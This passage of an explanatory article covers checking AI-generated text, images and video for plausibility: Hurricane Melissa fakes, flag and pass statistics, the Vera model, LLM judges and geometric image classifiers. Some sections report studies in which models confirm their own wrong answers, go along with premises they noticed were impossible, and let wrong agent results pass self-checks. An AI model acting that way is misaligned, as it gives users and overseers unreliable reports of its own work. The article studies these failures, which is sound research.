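# Checking AI-generated text, images and video against knowledge of the world

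## What a plausibility check is and what its result means

A plausibility check tests whether content agrees with general knowledge of the world, such as how big birds get, where a species lives or which way shadows fall. It needs no record of the particular event. People have always judged stories this way, and professional fact-checkers still do it by eye. The main reason to automate it is volume, because generative AI lets anyone produce fabricated content, meaning text, images, video or data that present as real something that did not happen or does not exist. The check works the same way whether the model made a mistake or a person meant to deceive. Automated versions now exist for commonsense statements, still images, video, the place and time of a photograph, wildlife records, posts that pair an image with a claim, and medical data. Some developers also use such checks to improve the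 generators themselves.

### Birds over the eye of Hurricane Melissa

At around 1 a.m. on 28 October 2025, hours before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica, an AI-generated picture of the storm appeared on X. It showed an enormous eye (the calm hole at a hurricane's centre) from miles up, with a flock of birds circling above it. Dozens of accounts reposted it. Two meteorologists explained to the news site Yale Climate Connections why it could not be a photograph, and Wilkins reported their reasoning in *Experts Alarmed as AI Image of Hurricane Melissa Featuring Birds*.

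Rich Grumm, who is retired from the US National Weather Service, objected to the scale. Given the size of the eye, he said, "these birds would be larger than football fields." Melissa's eye was about 10 miles (16 km) wide, so a bird that spans one hundredth of it would measure 160 m from wingtip to wingtip. That may be an underestimate, because hurricane forecasters use nautical miles. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 27* (2025), from a couple of hours before the picture appeared, and *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 28* (2025), from a few hours afterwards, both give the eye's width as about 10 nautical miles (18.5 km), which makes the bird's wingspan 185 m. The wandering albatross, which has the largest wingspan of any living bird, reaches 3.65 m.

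Perspective could explain the bird's apparent size, since a gull close to the camera can cover a whole ship on the horizon. For an albatross to look 160 m wide against the eye, it would have to be about 44 times closer to the camera than the eye was. If the camera was 20 km from the eye, the bird would have been about 450 m from the lens, flying at nearly the camera's height.

Lee Grenci, who used to teach meteorology at Penn State University, told Yale Climate Connections that the birds would have to be well above the summit of Mount Everest, where the air is too cold and thin for them to fly. The birds are therefore impossibly large if they are far from the camera and impossibly high if they are close to it.

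Grenci's objection is a little too strong. *Collision between a vulture and an aircraft* (1974), a short note in an ornithology journal, records that a Rüppell's griffon, an African vulture, hit an airliner at 37,000 feet (11,300 m) over Ivory Coast on 29 November 1973. That is about 2,400 m higher than Everest. One vulture at that height doesn't make a whole flock over a hurricane plausible, but a rule that no bird flies higher than Everest would be false.

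### The four steps

Every plausibility check, whether a meteorologist or a program carries it out, goes through the same steps.

1. Extract what the content asserts, that is, what has to be true if it is genuine. The picture puts a bird and a hurricane's eye in one frame, with the bird about a hundredth as wide.
2. Pick a constraint, the rule that the check applies. Here it is that no living bird has a wingspan much over 3.65 m.
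3. Measure the content against the constraint. The bird comes out at 160 m.
4. Decide at a threshold how large a violation is enough to flag the item. A bird 44 times too wide is over any threshold a sane person would set.

The fakes that circulated during Melissa show how each of these can go wrong. Extraction failed in a fact-check of a different image, a supposed photograph of flood damage in the town of Black River. Pictures of storm damage posted before the storm arrives are fake or old, so the time of posting is a useful constraint. Tereszcuk (2025), in *Photo That Shows Damage And Floods From Hurricane Melissa In Black River*, originally wrote that the image was posted before landfall, when it was posted afterwards. The article was corrected after a Russian fact-checking outlet pointed out the error. The constraint was sound, but applying it to the wrong time would have produced a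 false violation.

The constraints used in plausibility checks are often less reliable than they look. Someone checking the bird picture might first have applied the rule that birds don't fly in hurricanes, which is false. *Feather phenomenon* (Schrage, 2021) describes a radar study by the meteorologist Matthew Van Den Broeke of 33 Atlantic hurricanes that struck the US coast or Puerto Rico between 2011 and 2020. He found echoes from birds or insects in the eye of every one. The published version, *Bioscatter transport by tropical cyclones* (Van Den Broeke, 2022), covers 42 storm centres and reports the same result. More intense storms also tended to hold more animals, so one would expect to find birds in Melissa, a category 5 hurricane. A check that used this rule would have flagged the fake for a bad reason, and would flag genuine pictures for the same reason.

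Some constraints apply only because of the story that comes with the content. A video that spread in the same week seemed to show Hurricane Melissa's eye through a plane window. Hurricanes can reach 55,000 feet and commercial jets fly no higher than 43,000, according to The Independent's *This Hurricane Melissa viral video is not real*, so nobody could have filmed it from a passenger plane. This is a good check, but much of its force comes from the claim that the video was filmed from a passenger plane. If the poster had credited a high-altitude research aircraft, the constraint would not have applied. The check also depends on Melissa's height, since 55,000 feet is an upper limit and many hurricanes are lower. Melissa's cloud tops were colder than −80 °C, a sign of great height.

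In a case like the birds, automated checks struggle most with measurement. A person sees at once whether a gull is in the foreground, but a program that compares widths in pixels without estimating depth would find an impossibly large gull in many genuine seaside photographs. The choice of threshold matters when violations are smaller. If a bird is measured at 4.5 m and the measurement could be off by a third, a strict threshold flags some genuine photographs and a lenient one lets some fakes through. The detection rate is the share of fabricated items that the check flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of genuine items that it flags. A stricter threshold raises both rates, and a more lenient one lowers both.

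### Other evidence about the same storm

Plausibility is one of several kinds of evidence that an item is fake, and the others fail in different places.

An artefact detector is a classifier that looks for statistical traces left by a generator, whatever the content depicts. Tereszcuk ran the Black River image through such a tool, from the company Hive, and got a score of 99.8% likely AI-generated. The score is one tool's confidence in one image, and a reader can't turn it into odds that the verdict is right without a false-positive rate for flood photographs, which the article doesn't give. There is some reason to doubt detectors on this kind of picture. Drawing on their work at the human rights group WITNESS, anlen and Wojciak (2026) argue in *AI Detection Was Built for Faces. Climate Deception Targets Environments* that developers built most detectors to find doctored faces. When forensic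 teams examined a suspect video of the bombing of Tehran's Evin prison in June 2025, they found that many of the most advanced tools relied on there being people in the shot. Contextual analysis exposed the eye-of-the-storm footage of Melissa by showing that the scene was physically impossible.

An image can also look real but be implausible. *AI-generated Images* (2025), a post on the European Geosciences Union's blog, compares a real infrared satellite image of Hurricane Katrina with an AI-generated one of a tropical cyclone over France. The two look alike, but the AI-generated image shows the wrong storm structure and a location where such storms don't occur. Noticing these errors takes some knowledge of meteorology.

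Provenance is a record of where a file came from, carried by signed metadata or a watermark. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, ran a widely shared image of a Jamaican hospital with its roof torn off through Google's reverse image search, which flagged it as made with Google AI. A Google spokesperson confirmed that the image contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that several of the company's AI tools embed. Such a watermark is strong evidence that a particular company's tool was used, but weaker evidence about whether the scene is real. Google had said of an earlier picture that SynthID meant AI had generated or modified it, but that the company could not confirm how, or to what degree. A missing watermark proves even less, because many generators add none. Marks can also be removed. Chan and Sobhan (2025), in *Phony AI videos of Hurricane Melissa flood social media*, note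 that third-party tools easily remove the visible logo that OpenAI's video generator Sora puts on its clips.

Evidence retrieval means searching outside sources for documents or earlier copies relevant to the claim. Elmas (2025), in *AI videos, old storm footage mislabelled as 'Hurricane Melissa' online*, traced the clips in a compilation that claimed to show Melissa to earlier posts of other storms, including a tornado in Tennessee, Typhoon Yagi in Vietnam and a storm in Majorca. Because the clips showed real storms, checking their physics could not have exposed the false claim, and an artefact detector should have found nothing. Checking whether details fit the claimed place can sometimes help. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Deluge of AI-generated and old content masks true impact of Hurricane Melissa* points out a US flag in a similar compilation, which is odd for Jamaica, though not impossible.

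These categories overlap a little. The arithmetic above used Melissa's measured eye width, which is strictly a record of the particular event and so belongs to evidence retrieval. A rough knowledge of hurricanes would have been enough, because the bird would still span 32 m if the eye were only two miles wide.

The hospital picture is harder to catch with a plausibility check because nothing in it is impossible. Hurricanes tear roofs off hospitals, and Melissa did damage the Black River Hospital, which some captions named. Full Fact had to compare the image with satellite pictures of the real site to find that the layout and surroundings didn't match.

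### What a flag is worth

Suppose a platform runs an automated plausibility check on everything its users post about a storm. The check flags 60% of fabricated items and wrongly flags 10% of genuine ones. Whether a flagged item is probably fake also depends on the base rate, which is the share of fabricated items among all the items checked.

Write π for the base rate, D for the detection rate and F for the false-positive rate. Out of everything checked, a share πD is fabricated and flagged, and a share (1 − π)F is genuine and flagged. The share of flags that are right is therefore

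πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

If 2% of 10,000 posts are fabricated, a check that flags 60% of fabricated posts and 10% of genuine ones will flag 120 fabricated posts and 980 genuine ones. Only 120 of those 1,100 flags, or about 11%, are correct. A moderator who deleted every flagged post would remove about eight genuine posts for each fabricated one. During a hurricane, some of those genuine posts would be from people whose streets are flooded.

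The formula also shows when a flag becomes useful. Each row after the first changes one of the three numbers.

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Base rate | Share of flags that are right | Share of passes that are fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 2% | 11% | 0.9% |
| 100% | 10% | 2% | 17% | 0% |
| 60% | 1% | 2% | 55% | 0.8% |
| 60% | 10% | 30% | 72% | 16% |

Catching every fake barely makes flags more reliable, because genuine items still far outnumber fakes among the flagged items. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth helps a great deal. This is the main reason to use constraints that are close to physical law. A genuine photograph almost never breaks one, so most false flags come from faulty extraction or measurement. A rule such as "sharks don't swim through hotel pools" only describes how sharks usually behave, so a genuine photograph can break it.

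A higher base rate helps as much as a better check, so it makes sense to run checks on items that already look suspect. Eurovision News Spotlight advises extra suspicion of any shark in hurricane footage, however plausible it seems, which amounts to assuming a high π. The original hoax, a shark pasted onto a picture of a motorway, has circulated for at least 14 years, and dozens of AI-made sharks appeared during Hurricane Melissa, so a new one is very likely to be fake. Spotlight accepts that a real shark may come ashore one day, in which case its advice will produce a false positive.

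### What a pass is worth

Violating a constraint counts against an item. Passing means only that this check found no violation of the constraint it tested, though it is very tempting to treat a pass as proof that the item is sound.

The likelihood ratio of a result measures how much it should move anyone's opinion. It is the probability of that result for a fabricated item, divided by its probability for a genuine one, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the new odds. For a flag the ratio is D/F, and for a pass it is

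(1 − D) / (1 − F).

With the numbers above, a flag multiplies the odds of fabrication by 6, and a pass multiplies them by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. An item with a 2% chance of being fake before the check has a 0.9% chance after passing it. This reduction is modest, and the final chance is low mainly because the base rate was already low. In the last row of the table, where 30% of the items are fabricated, 16% of those that pass are fake.

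As the constraint becomes more certain and F approaches zero, the ratio for a flag grows without limit, reaching 600 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The ratio for a pass falls only from 0.44 to 0.40, and it can never fall below 1 − D. A pass can become much stronger evidence only if the check catches more fakes, but many fakes, like the hospital, show things that could have happened.

A pass is even weaker evidence when a check has low coverage, meaning that it can test only a small share of items. The wingspan constraint, for example, needs a bird and something of known size in the same frame, and most hurricane pictures have neither. Suppose a check flags 90% of the fakes it can test but can test only one in ten. It then detects 9% of all fakes, and the likelihood ratio of a pass is at least 0.91, where 1 would mean that a pass is no evidence either way. If fakes and genuine items are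 equally likely to be untestable, the likelihood ratio of "not tested" is exactly 1, so reporting such items as "passed" overstates the evidence. Specialised detectors also have limited coverage, and anlen and Wojciak doubt that anyone can build one for every kind of disaster footage.

Several independent checks can provide stronger evidence than one. Two flags with a likelihood ratio of 6 each multiply the odds by 36, which raises an initial probability of 2% to about 42%. This calculation only works if the checks are independent. If two constraints rely on the same misread caption, they will fail together, and the second flag adds nothing.

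A check's detection rate, treated so far as fixed, changes over time. Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard, a company that tracks online misinformation, told Chan and Sobhan that many of the old giveaways, such as unnatural motion and missing fingers, are disappearing as the generators improve. The rate can also fall sharply against an adaptive adversary, someone who knows which checks will be run and makes content to pass them. Plenty of the Melissa fakes came from people who weren't hiding anything. According to Full Fact's *Video appearing to show Hurricane Melissa from above is AI*, the plane-window video began on TikTok with a caption that called it a simulation, and lost the caption as others shared it. Someone who did want to deceive, and had read Grumm's objection, would only need to leave out the birds. The wingspan check's detection rate against such makers is zero. If the check still wrongly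 flags 10% of genuine pictures, the likelihood ratio of a pass becomes 1/0.9, or about 1.1, so passing is weak evidence that the picture is a fake.

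## Scoring everyday statements: the Vera model

A plausibility check starts by extracting what the content asserts. For written text this step is almost done, because a declarative sentence is already an assertion. The harder step is specifying the constraints to check it against. Nobody could write out all the rules needed to judge that a marble would float on mercury rather than sink. Vera, the model that Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced in *VERA* (2023), learned from examples instead.

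Vera takes one declarative sentence and returns a score from 0 to 1. A score near 1 means the model is confident the sentence is true, a score near 0 means it is confident the sentence is false, and any score under 0.5 flags the sentence. The model has roughly 5 billion parameters and relies only on what it learned in training, without looking anything up. It was trained first as part of T5, a general-purpose language model from Google, and then on labelled everyday statements.

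### Seven million statements, most of them false

People rarely write down obvious facts, such as that scissors cut paper, and they write down obvious falsehoods even more rarely, so ordinary text contains few everyday statements labelled true or false. Liu and colleagues made about 7 million of these from 19 sets of commonsense questions and two knowledge bases, which are large collections of everyday facts.

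The question sets gave about 400,000 statements. A program joined each multiple-choice question to each of its answers, so a question about what cuts paper would become one true statement about scissors and several false ones about the other options. For nine of the sets, the team added more false statements by sampling 50 answers to each question from a small language model. They kept the three least probable answers, if each had a probability below 0.15, because more probable answers were too often plausible.

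The knowledge bases supplied about 6 million statements. Their entries are mostly true, so a program made three false versions of each by replacing the subject with a random one. "Bicycles have two wheels" might become "rivers have two wheels". These false versions are easy to spot, and a few are accidentally true, such as "motorcycles have two wheels". The team therefore trained Vera on this noisy material first and on the questions afterwards.

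Vera's training data is slightly odd for a model meant to catch other models' mistakes. Random swaps produce nonsense, and the machine-made answers are ones to which a language model assigned a low probability. When a language model makes a mistake, it has usually given the wrong words a high probability. The wrong answers that people wrote for exams are probably closer to the mistakes models make. Still, the machine-made falsehoods raised accuracy on benchmarks that Vera had not trained on.

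### The three losses and the temperature

Vera turns a sentence into a vector h, reduces the vector to a single number z (the logit), and converts z into a score between 0 and 1, s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, a penalty with three parts.

The binary loss applies to each sentence separately. For a sentence with score s, it is −log s if the sentence is true and −log(1 − s) if it is false. A true sentence that scores 0.96 has a loss of 0.04, and one that scores 0.04 has a loss of 3.2.

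The multi-class loss looks at all the sentences made from one question and rewards the model for ranking the true one above its rivals:

−log( e^(z of the true sentence) / sum of e^z over the whole group ).

A model trained on this loss alone could learn to rank answers without learning which score separates true statements from false ones. Removing the binary loss substantially reduced accuracy on yes/no questions.

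The contrastive loss works on the vectors. For each sentence it compares the similarity to sentences with the same label against the similarity to all the others in the batch:

−log( sum of e^(cos/τ) over sentences with the same label / sum of e^(cos/τ) over all other sentences ).

The function cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, and τ is a constant set to 0.05. Two sentences that share nearly all their words tend to get nearly the same vector, and this loss penalises that similarity when one sentence is true and the other false. It has a tenth of the weight of the other two losses and helped mostly on unseen benchmarks.

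After training, Vera was overconfident. Liu and colleagues corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number T before computing the score. If T were 2, for example, the score for a logit of 4 would fall from 0.98 to 0.88. Scaling doesn't move any score across 0.5 or change the ranking of statements. To choose T, the team sorted held-out statements into ten bins by score and minimised the average gap between each bin's mean score and its share of true statements. The remaining gap was at most 3% on the commonsense benchmarks.

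That calibration holds only when the share of true statements is similar to that in the benchmarks. Where nearly every statement is true, a statement that scores 0.1 is much less than 90% likely to be false.

### A marble in mercury

In February 2023 a user reported that ChatGPT had written that a marble would sink to the bottom of a bowl of mercury because it is much less dense than mercury. Glass has a density of about 2.5 grams per cubic centimetre and mercury about 13.5, so a glass marble actually floats, with less than a fifth of its volume under the surface. Vera scored ChatGPT's sentence 0.04 and a corrected version, in which the marble floats, 0.96.

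A reader could catch this error by knowing that marbles float on mercury, or by noticing that the sentence contradicts itself, since less dense things don't sink. The score doesn't show which method Vera used, if either. The meteorologist who objected to the birds over Hurricane Melissa could point out that their wingspan would have been longer than a football field, and anyone could check his arithmetic. A moderator who has only a score of 0.04 has no such argument to present or check.

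A model can also judge a statement correctly for the wrong reason. *Counterfactual Samples Constructing and Training for Commonsense Statements Estimation* (2024) gives the example "Mr. July ordered wires for dinner at a Chinese restaurant". The sentence is absurd because nobody eats wires, but a model that rejected it because of the odd surname would also be marked correct. The paper's method generates altered training sentences that steer a model towards the words that matter.

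### Results in 2023

| Model | Benchmarks seen in training | Unseen, similar tasks | Unseen, more distant tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 85.51% | 81.65% | 83.37% |
| Flan-T5 (Google) | 79.50% | 77.62% | 78.89% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.41% | 71.03% | 78.87% |
| GPT-4 | 72.35% | 77.40% | 70.29% |

Vera beat every model the team tried, including some with many times its parameters, but its margin over GPT-4 is doubtful. For most models, the team compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to get a graded score. OpenAI's interface did not provide these probabilities for GPT-4 or ChatGPT, so the team scored each answer as 1 or 0 and added a little random noise to break ties. If GPT-4 said yes to two of four answers, the choice between them was random. Liu and colleagues say that this may understate both models' performance. GPT-4's accuracies on the individual benchmarks are also all whole percentages,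 which suggests that the team tested it on only about a hundred questions from each.

Most of these benchmarks are multiple-choice, so a model only has to rank the true sentence above a few false ones. A platform checking posts has to judge each sentence without alternatives to compare it with. On the benchmarks that test this, Vera's accuracy ranged from 93% on questions about spatial relations to 65% on StrategyQA, whose questions take several unstated steps of reasoning. Guessing would get about half of the questions right.

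The test closest to real use was small. The team collected 27 commonsense errors by ChatGPT that people had posted online and wrote a corrected version of each. Vera flagged 74% of the errors (its recall), and 91% of its flags were right (its precision). That works out to 20 of the 27 errors flagged, along with 2 of the 27 corrections.

A flag from Vera therefore multiplied the odds that a statement was false by about 10. Half the statements in this test were false; if 2% had been, only 17% of the flags would have been right. Someone had also found the 27 errors glaring enough to post, and subtler ones are presumably harder to detect.

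The two wrong flags seem to be among the examples in the paper. Vera gave a score of 0.86 to the false claim that a lunar eclipse can happen the day after a solar eclipse, and 0.48 to the correction. The two kinds of eclipse are always about two weeks apart or more. It gave 0.80 to the false claim that a triangle can have a diagonal, and 0.28 to the correction. Both corrections differ from the false claims by the word "impossible". Two cases are weak evidence, but Liu and colleagues also warn that Vera is not very robust to negation or paraphrase.

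### What falls outside the scope

Vera is designed only for statements that stand alone and that anyone could judge from common knowledge. It excludes encyclopedic facts, such as the capital of Slovenia. This greatly limits its use against fabricated content, because most of what a model or a liar invents is of the excluded kind. For example, a chatbot might write that a cyclist in Leeds handed in a wallet containing £300 at a library in March. Even if none of it happened, the story is consistent with common sense. So is an invented citation with an ordinary surname, a recent year and a dull title. Detecting either fabrication requires retrieving evidence.

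Vera therefore covers few of the fabrications that people worry about most. It scores any sentence without flagging those that are out of scope, so an invented event that scores 0.8 looks as if it has passed a check. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a guard that first decides whether a sentence is in scope.

Someone writing to deceive has an even easier time. A lie only works if readers find it plausible, so a competent lie will already get a good commonsense score. If a draft did score low, rewording it without changing the lie might be enough to raise the score, because the model is vulnerable to paraphrase.

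### Language models as judges

After Vera, *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that measures how far a sentence's vector moves when a detail is added. Adding "black" to "There is a penguin" moves the vector much less than adding "green". On a test of ranking the likely colours of objects, the best version reached a rank correlation with human judgements of 0.63, compared with 0.59 for Vera and 0.47 and 0.57 for two 7-billion-parameter language models simply asked to rank the colours. The method needs no special training, but it only ranks details against each other and has no threshold below which a sentence counts as false, so it can't flag false sentences by itself.

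In practice, general-purpose language models took over this job. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes using one language model to check another's output as a default tool of AI oversight. Unlike Vera, a general model can read long passages with their context and needs no special training for the task.

Models often check their own answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched the answers of reasoning models for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 family and 73% of those from DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for two older families. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes explicitly training a model to verify its own solutions, which also made it better at checking other models' solutions. *Can Terminal Agents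 Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) reports that ten AI agents tried to verify their finished command-line work more than 99% of the time. When a check reported an error, the error was real in about 93% of cases, but many wrong results passed the checks.

Self-checks on factual questions are similarly lopsided. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, 75.5% of them correctly, and then judged its own answers. It confirmed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so an answer that passed the self-check still had an 18% chance of being wrong, down from 24.5% before the check. The model was much better at rejecting wrong answers that it had not produced itself.

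Other set-ups strike a different balance between catching errors and raising false alarms. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models that checked their own reasoning flagged 75.7% of the wrong responses and about a quarter of the right ones. The rows below don't rank the methods, because the tasks differ, but they show how far each method's results can be trusted.

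| Check | Detection rate | False-positive rate | A flag multiplies the odds of error by | A pass multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera on ChatGPT's posted errors | 74% | 7% | 10 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 3 on its own trivia answers | 32% | 2% | 16 | 0.69 |
| Models on their own reasoning | 76% | 25% | 3 | 0.32 |

Newer general models still make commonsense errors of the kind Vera was meant to catch. One well-known example is the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini all recommended walking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong in all 20 trials when given only the question, but right in 85% when the prompt made it spell out the situation and the task first.

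Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built 1,145 such traps, each a request with an impossible premise obscured by distracting numbers. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided 54.8% of them, and eight models avoided fewer than 30%. The team kept only questions that had fooled a strong model, so these rates don't show how often such errors occur in everyday use.

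In a follow-up, they took cases in which a model had noticed an impossible premise but gone along with the request anyway, and asked about the premise separately, without the task. All four models they tried got more than 90% of these cases right. This doesn't cover cases in which a model never noticed the problem, but it is a fairly good argument for checking a claim in a fresh conversation, even with the same model.

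### Errors that the generator and the checker share

A fresh conversation doesn't help if the model is simply mistaken. Some tasks, such as Sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. Lu and colleagues compared 37 models on nine benchmarks, including one of commonsense questions, and found that this isn't true of questions about everyday or specialist knowledge. Checking an answer to such a question takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it, so a model that lacks the knowledge fails at both.

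Across those benchmarks, models gained least from checking their own answers, and a checker accepted more wrong answers the more its own solutions resembled the generator's. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, found a similar bias in six models that answer questions about medical images, each of which was more likely to accept its own errors than another model's.

Using a checker from another company helps less than one would hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one in three by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.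 A model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

Gorbett and colleagues worked out how much this costs. Suppose two checkers judge the same false statements, the first wrongly accepts a share p₁ of them, and the second a share p₂. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

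p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two checkers each accept 20% of false statements and their errors are independent, only 4% of false statements get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, the average the team measured between models of the same family, 9.8% do. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation to 0.26, which reduces the figure to 8.2% in this example. Halving one checker's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce it more, to 6.3%.

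In tests of 15 open-weight models on five datasets, a simple classifier read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type of classifier, the figures were 8.4% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs.

Lu and colleagues found real gains from checkers of another family, which seems to contradict Gorbett and colleagues' result. However, Lu and colleagues mostly compared such checkers with a model checking itself or a close relative, on tasks that included mathematics and logic, whereas Gorbett and colleagues had two models judge the same fixed claims. A different model is probably better than the same one, but only by a small and unreliable margin on questions of plain fact.

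One way to find shared errors without knowing the answers is to present each claim along with its opposite. A checker that accepts both that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and that it is smaller must be wrong about one of them. But this test only exposes checkers that contradict themselves. Vera's verdicts on the eclipses were consistent, since it accepted the false sentence and rejected the true one. Gorbett and colleagues found many shared errors of this form, which no contradiction test can detect. On three of their datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the test could certify only 2% to 11%.

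Adding judges runs into the same limit. The nine judge models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, or about 50, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider.

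Vera, a purpose-built checker, caught 20 of ChatGPT's 27 errors, but Liu and colleagues did not measure whether it tends to be wrong on the same statements as the models it checks. The closest recent evidence suggests that it might be. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared dedicated decision models with language-model judges at grading against a rubric, and found that the two kinds tended to be wrong in the same cases. The study included only two dedicated models, and it couldn't determine whether the shared errors came from similar training data, unstated grading conventions or one of several other causes.

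At least one cause of models' errors about everyday facts is visible in the text they learn from. People write "black sheep" far more often than "white sheep", because "black sheep" is an idiom and there is rarely a need to mention that a sheep is white. Cui and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overestimated how likely a sheep is to be black. A generator and a checker that learned from such text would tend to share this error. Of the models Cui and colleagues tested, EVA-CLIP scored colours and shapes best. It was trained on pictures paired with text, including pictures of sheep.

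## Still images: perspective, shadows and impossible combinations

Perspective is a more reliable source of constraints than written text, because it follows from the way light travels and doesn't depend on what people choose to write down. The hard part with pictures is finding and measuring the lines, objects and shadows, which a program must do before it can test them. Pictures can also break rules unrelated to geometry. For example, Albert Einstein died in 1955, so no genuine photograph shows him with a smartphone.

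### Why parallel lines meet at one point

In the simplest model of a camera, light passes through a pinhole and lands on a flat sensor at a distance f from it. A point X to the right of the pinhole, Y above it and Z in front of it appears in the picture at (fX/Z, fY/Z). Dividing by Z makes distant things look smaller.

Now follow a straight line that starts at this point and runs in the direction (a, b, c). After t steps it reaches a point that appears at

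( f(X + ta) / (Z + tc), f(Y + tb) / (Z + tc) ).

As t grows, the starting position matters less, and the image approaches (fa/c, fb/c), the line's vanishing point. This point depends only on the line's direction, so parallel lines in the scene converge on the same point in the picture.

Suppose f = 1 and two kerbs run in the direction (1, 0, 2), starting 4 metres ahead of the camera, one a metre to its left and the other a metre to its right. On the picture's horizontal axis they start at −0.25 and 0.25. After 48 steps in that direction they are at 0.47 and 0.49, and both keep approaching 0.5. Parallel lines don't converge if the depth component c of their direction is 0, because they are then parallel to the sensor. The upright edges of a building in front of a level camera, for example, stay parallel in the picture.

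Real photographs contain other exceptions. A fish-eye lens bends straight lines, and houses on a curving street face different ways, so their edges need not meet at one point. Small measurement errors can also move the meeting point a long way. Suppose two edges lie 200 pixels apart and converge at a point 2,000 pixels away. If a program misjudges one edge's slope by one pixel in a hundred, the meeting point moves by about 200 pixels. A check with a strict threshold would therefore flag genuine photographs because of the line detector's errors.

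### Why shadows point back to the light

A shadow falls where an object blocks the straight path from a light, so the light, the blocking point on the object and the shadow point lie on one straight line. A pinhole camera keeps straight lines straight, so the three points also line up in the picture. Anyone can draw a line on the picture from the tip of a lamp-post's shadow through the tip of the lamp-post, do the same for another object, and extend both lines. If there is only one light, all such lines must meet at the light's image, which may lie far outside the frame.

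The sun is so distant that its rays are practically parallel, so in a sunlit photo, lines joining points on objects to the matching points on their shadows should meet at a vanishing point. When the sun is behind the photographer, these lines extend from the object through the shadow and meet below the horizon. A checker can also use the lines to work out the sun's position and compare it with a claimed date and place.

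The laborious step is matching each point of the shadow to the point on the object that cast it, which is easy for the tip of a pole but hard for the edge of a coat. Shadows in an image need not all point the same way, though people often fall back on this cruder rule. When the sun is in front of the camera, shadows on flat ground fan out towards the viewer, pointing left for people on the left and right for people on the right.

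### Classifiers that see only the geometry

Drawing these lines by hand takes an analyst a while for each picture. In 2013, Eric Kee, James O'Brien and Hany Farid published a way to expose doctored photographs from their shadows. But in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (2023), Sarkar, Mai and colleagues judged that explicit rules of this kind could not be automated at scale, and trained classifiers to tell photographs from generated images by geometry alone.

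They collected 400,000 photographs of rooms and 125,000 street scenes, captioned them with two existing models, and gave the captions to four image generators. Each photograph therefore had generated counterparts of roughly the same scene. From every image they derived three descriptions, and each of three classifiers saw only one:

- the outlines of objects and their shadows, as black-and-white shapes;
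- the perspective field, an estimate for every pixel of which way is up and how far above or below the horizon the camera is looking;
- a list of the straight line segments in the image.

Colour and texture could still have affected the results if the images in the test differed obviously. The team therefore trained an ordinary classifier on the pixels, using images from the generator Kandinsky 3. It classified 97.43% of the indoor images correctly. They then tested the geometric classifiers on the images that it got wrong or couldn't decide on. This hard set contained about 6% of the generated indoor images in the test and 1.5% of the outdoor ones.

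Sarkar and colleagues report scores as AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a randomly chosen generated image as more likely to be generated than a randomly chosen photograph. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. On indoor images that the pixel classifier couldn't classify confidently, it scored 0.51 and the line-segment classifier scored 0.82. On the outdoor ones, the perspective-field classifier reached 0.84. The geometric classifiers also scored up to 0.82 on images that the pixel classifier had misclassified.

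The supplement to *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* checks whether the classifiers had only learned that generated rooms contain, for example, fewer lines. It gives a separate, much simpler model statistics such as the number and average length of the lines or the number of shadows. The trained classifiers did much better than this model on the full test sets.

| What the classifier sees | Trained classifier, indoor | Trained classifier, outdoor | Hand-built statistics, indoor | Hand-built statistics, outdoor |
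|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and shadow outlines | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Perspective field | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Line segments | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Pixels | 0.93 | 0.72 | n/a | n/a |

Three classifiers are more useful than one if they fail on different images. For a set of indoor images generated by Stable Diffusion XL, the line-segment and perspective-field classifiers each caught 87% and the shadow classifier caught 65%. The first two both missed the same 3.7% of the images, more than twice the 1.6% expected if their errors were independent. The shadow classifier caught only 40% of the images that both had missed, compared with 65% of the whole set, although the paper calls it complementary to the others.

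### Errors of perspective or habits of composition

The classifiers clearly picked up something beyond simple counts. Whether that something was bad geometry is less clear.

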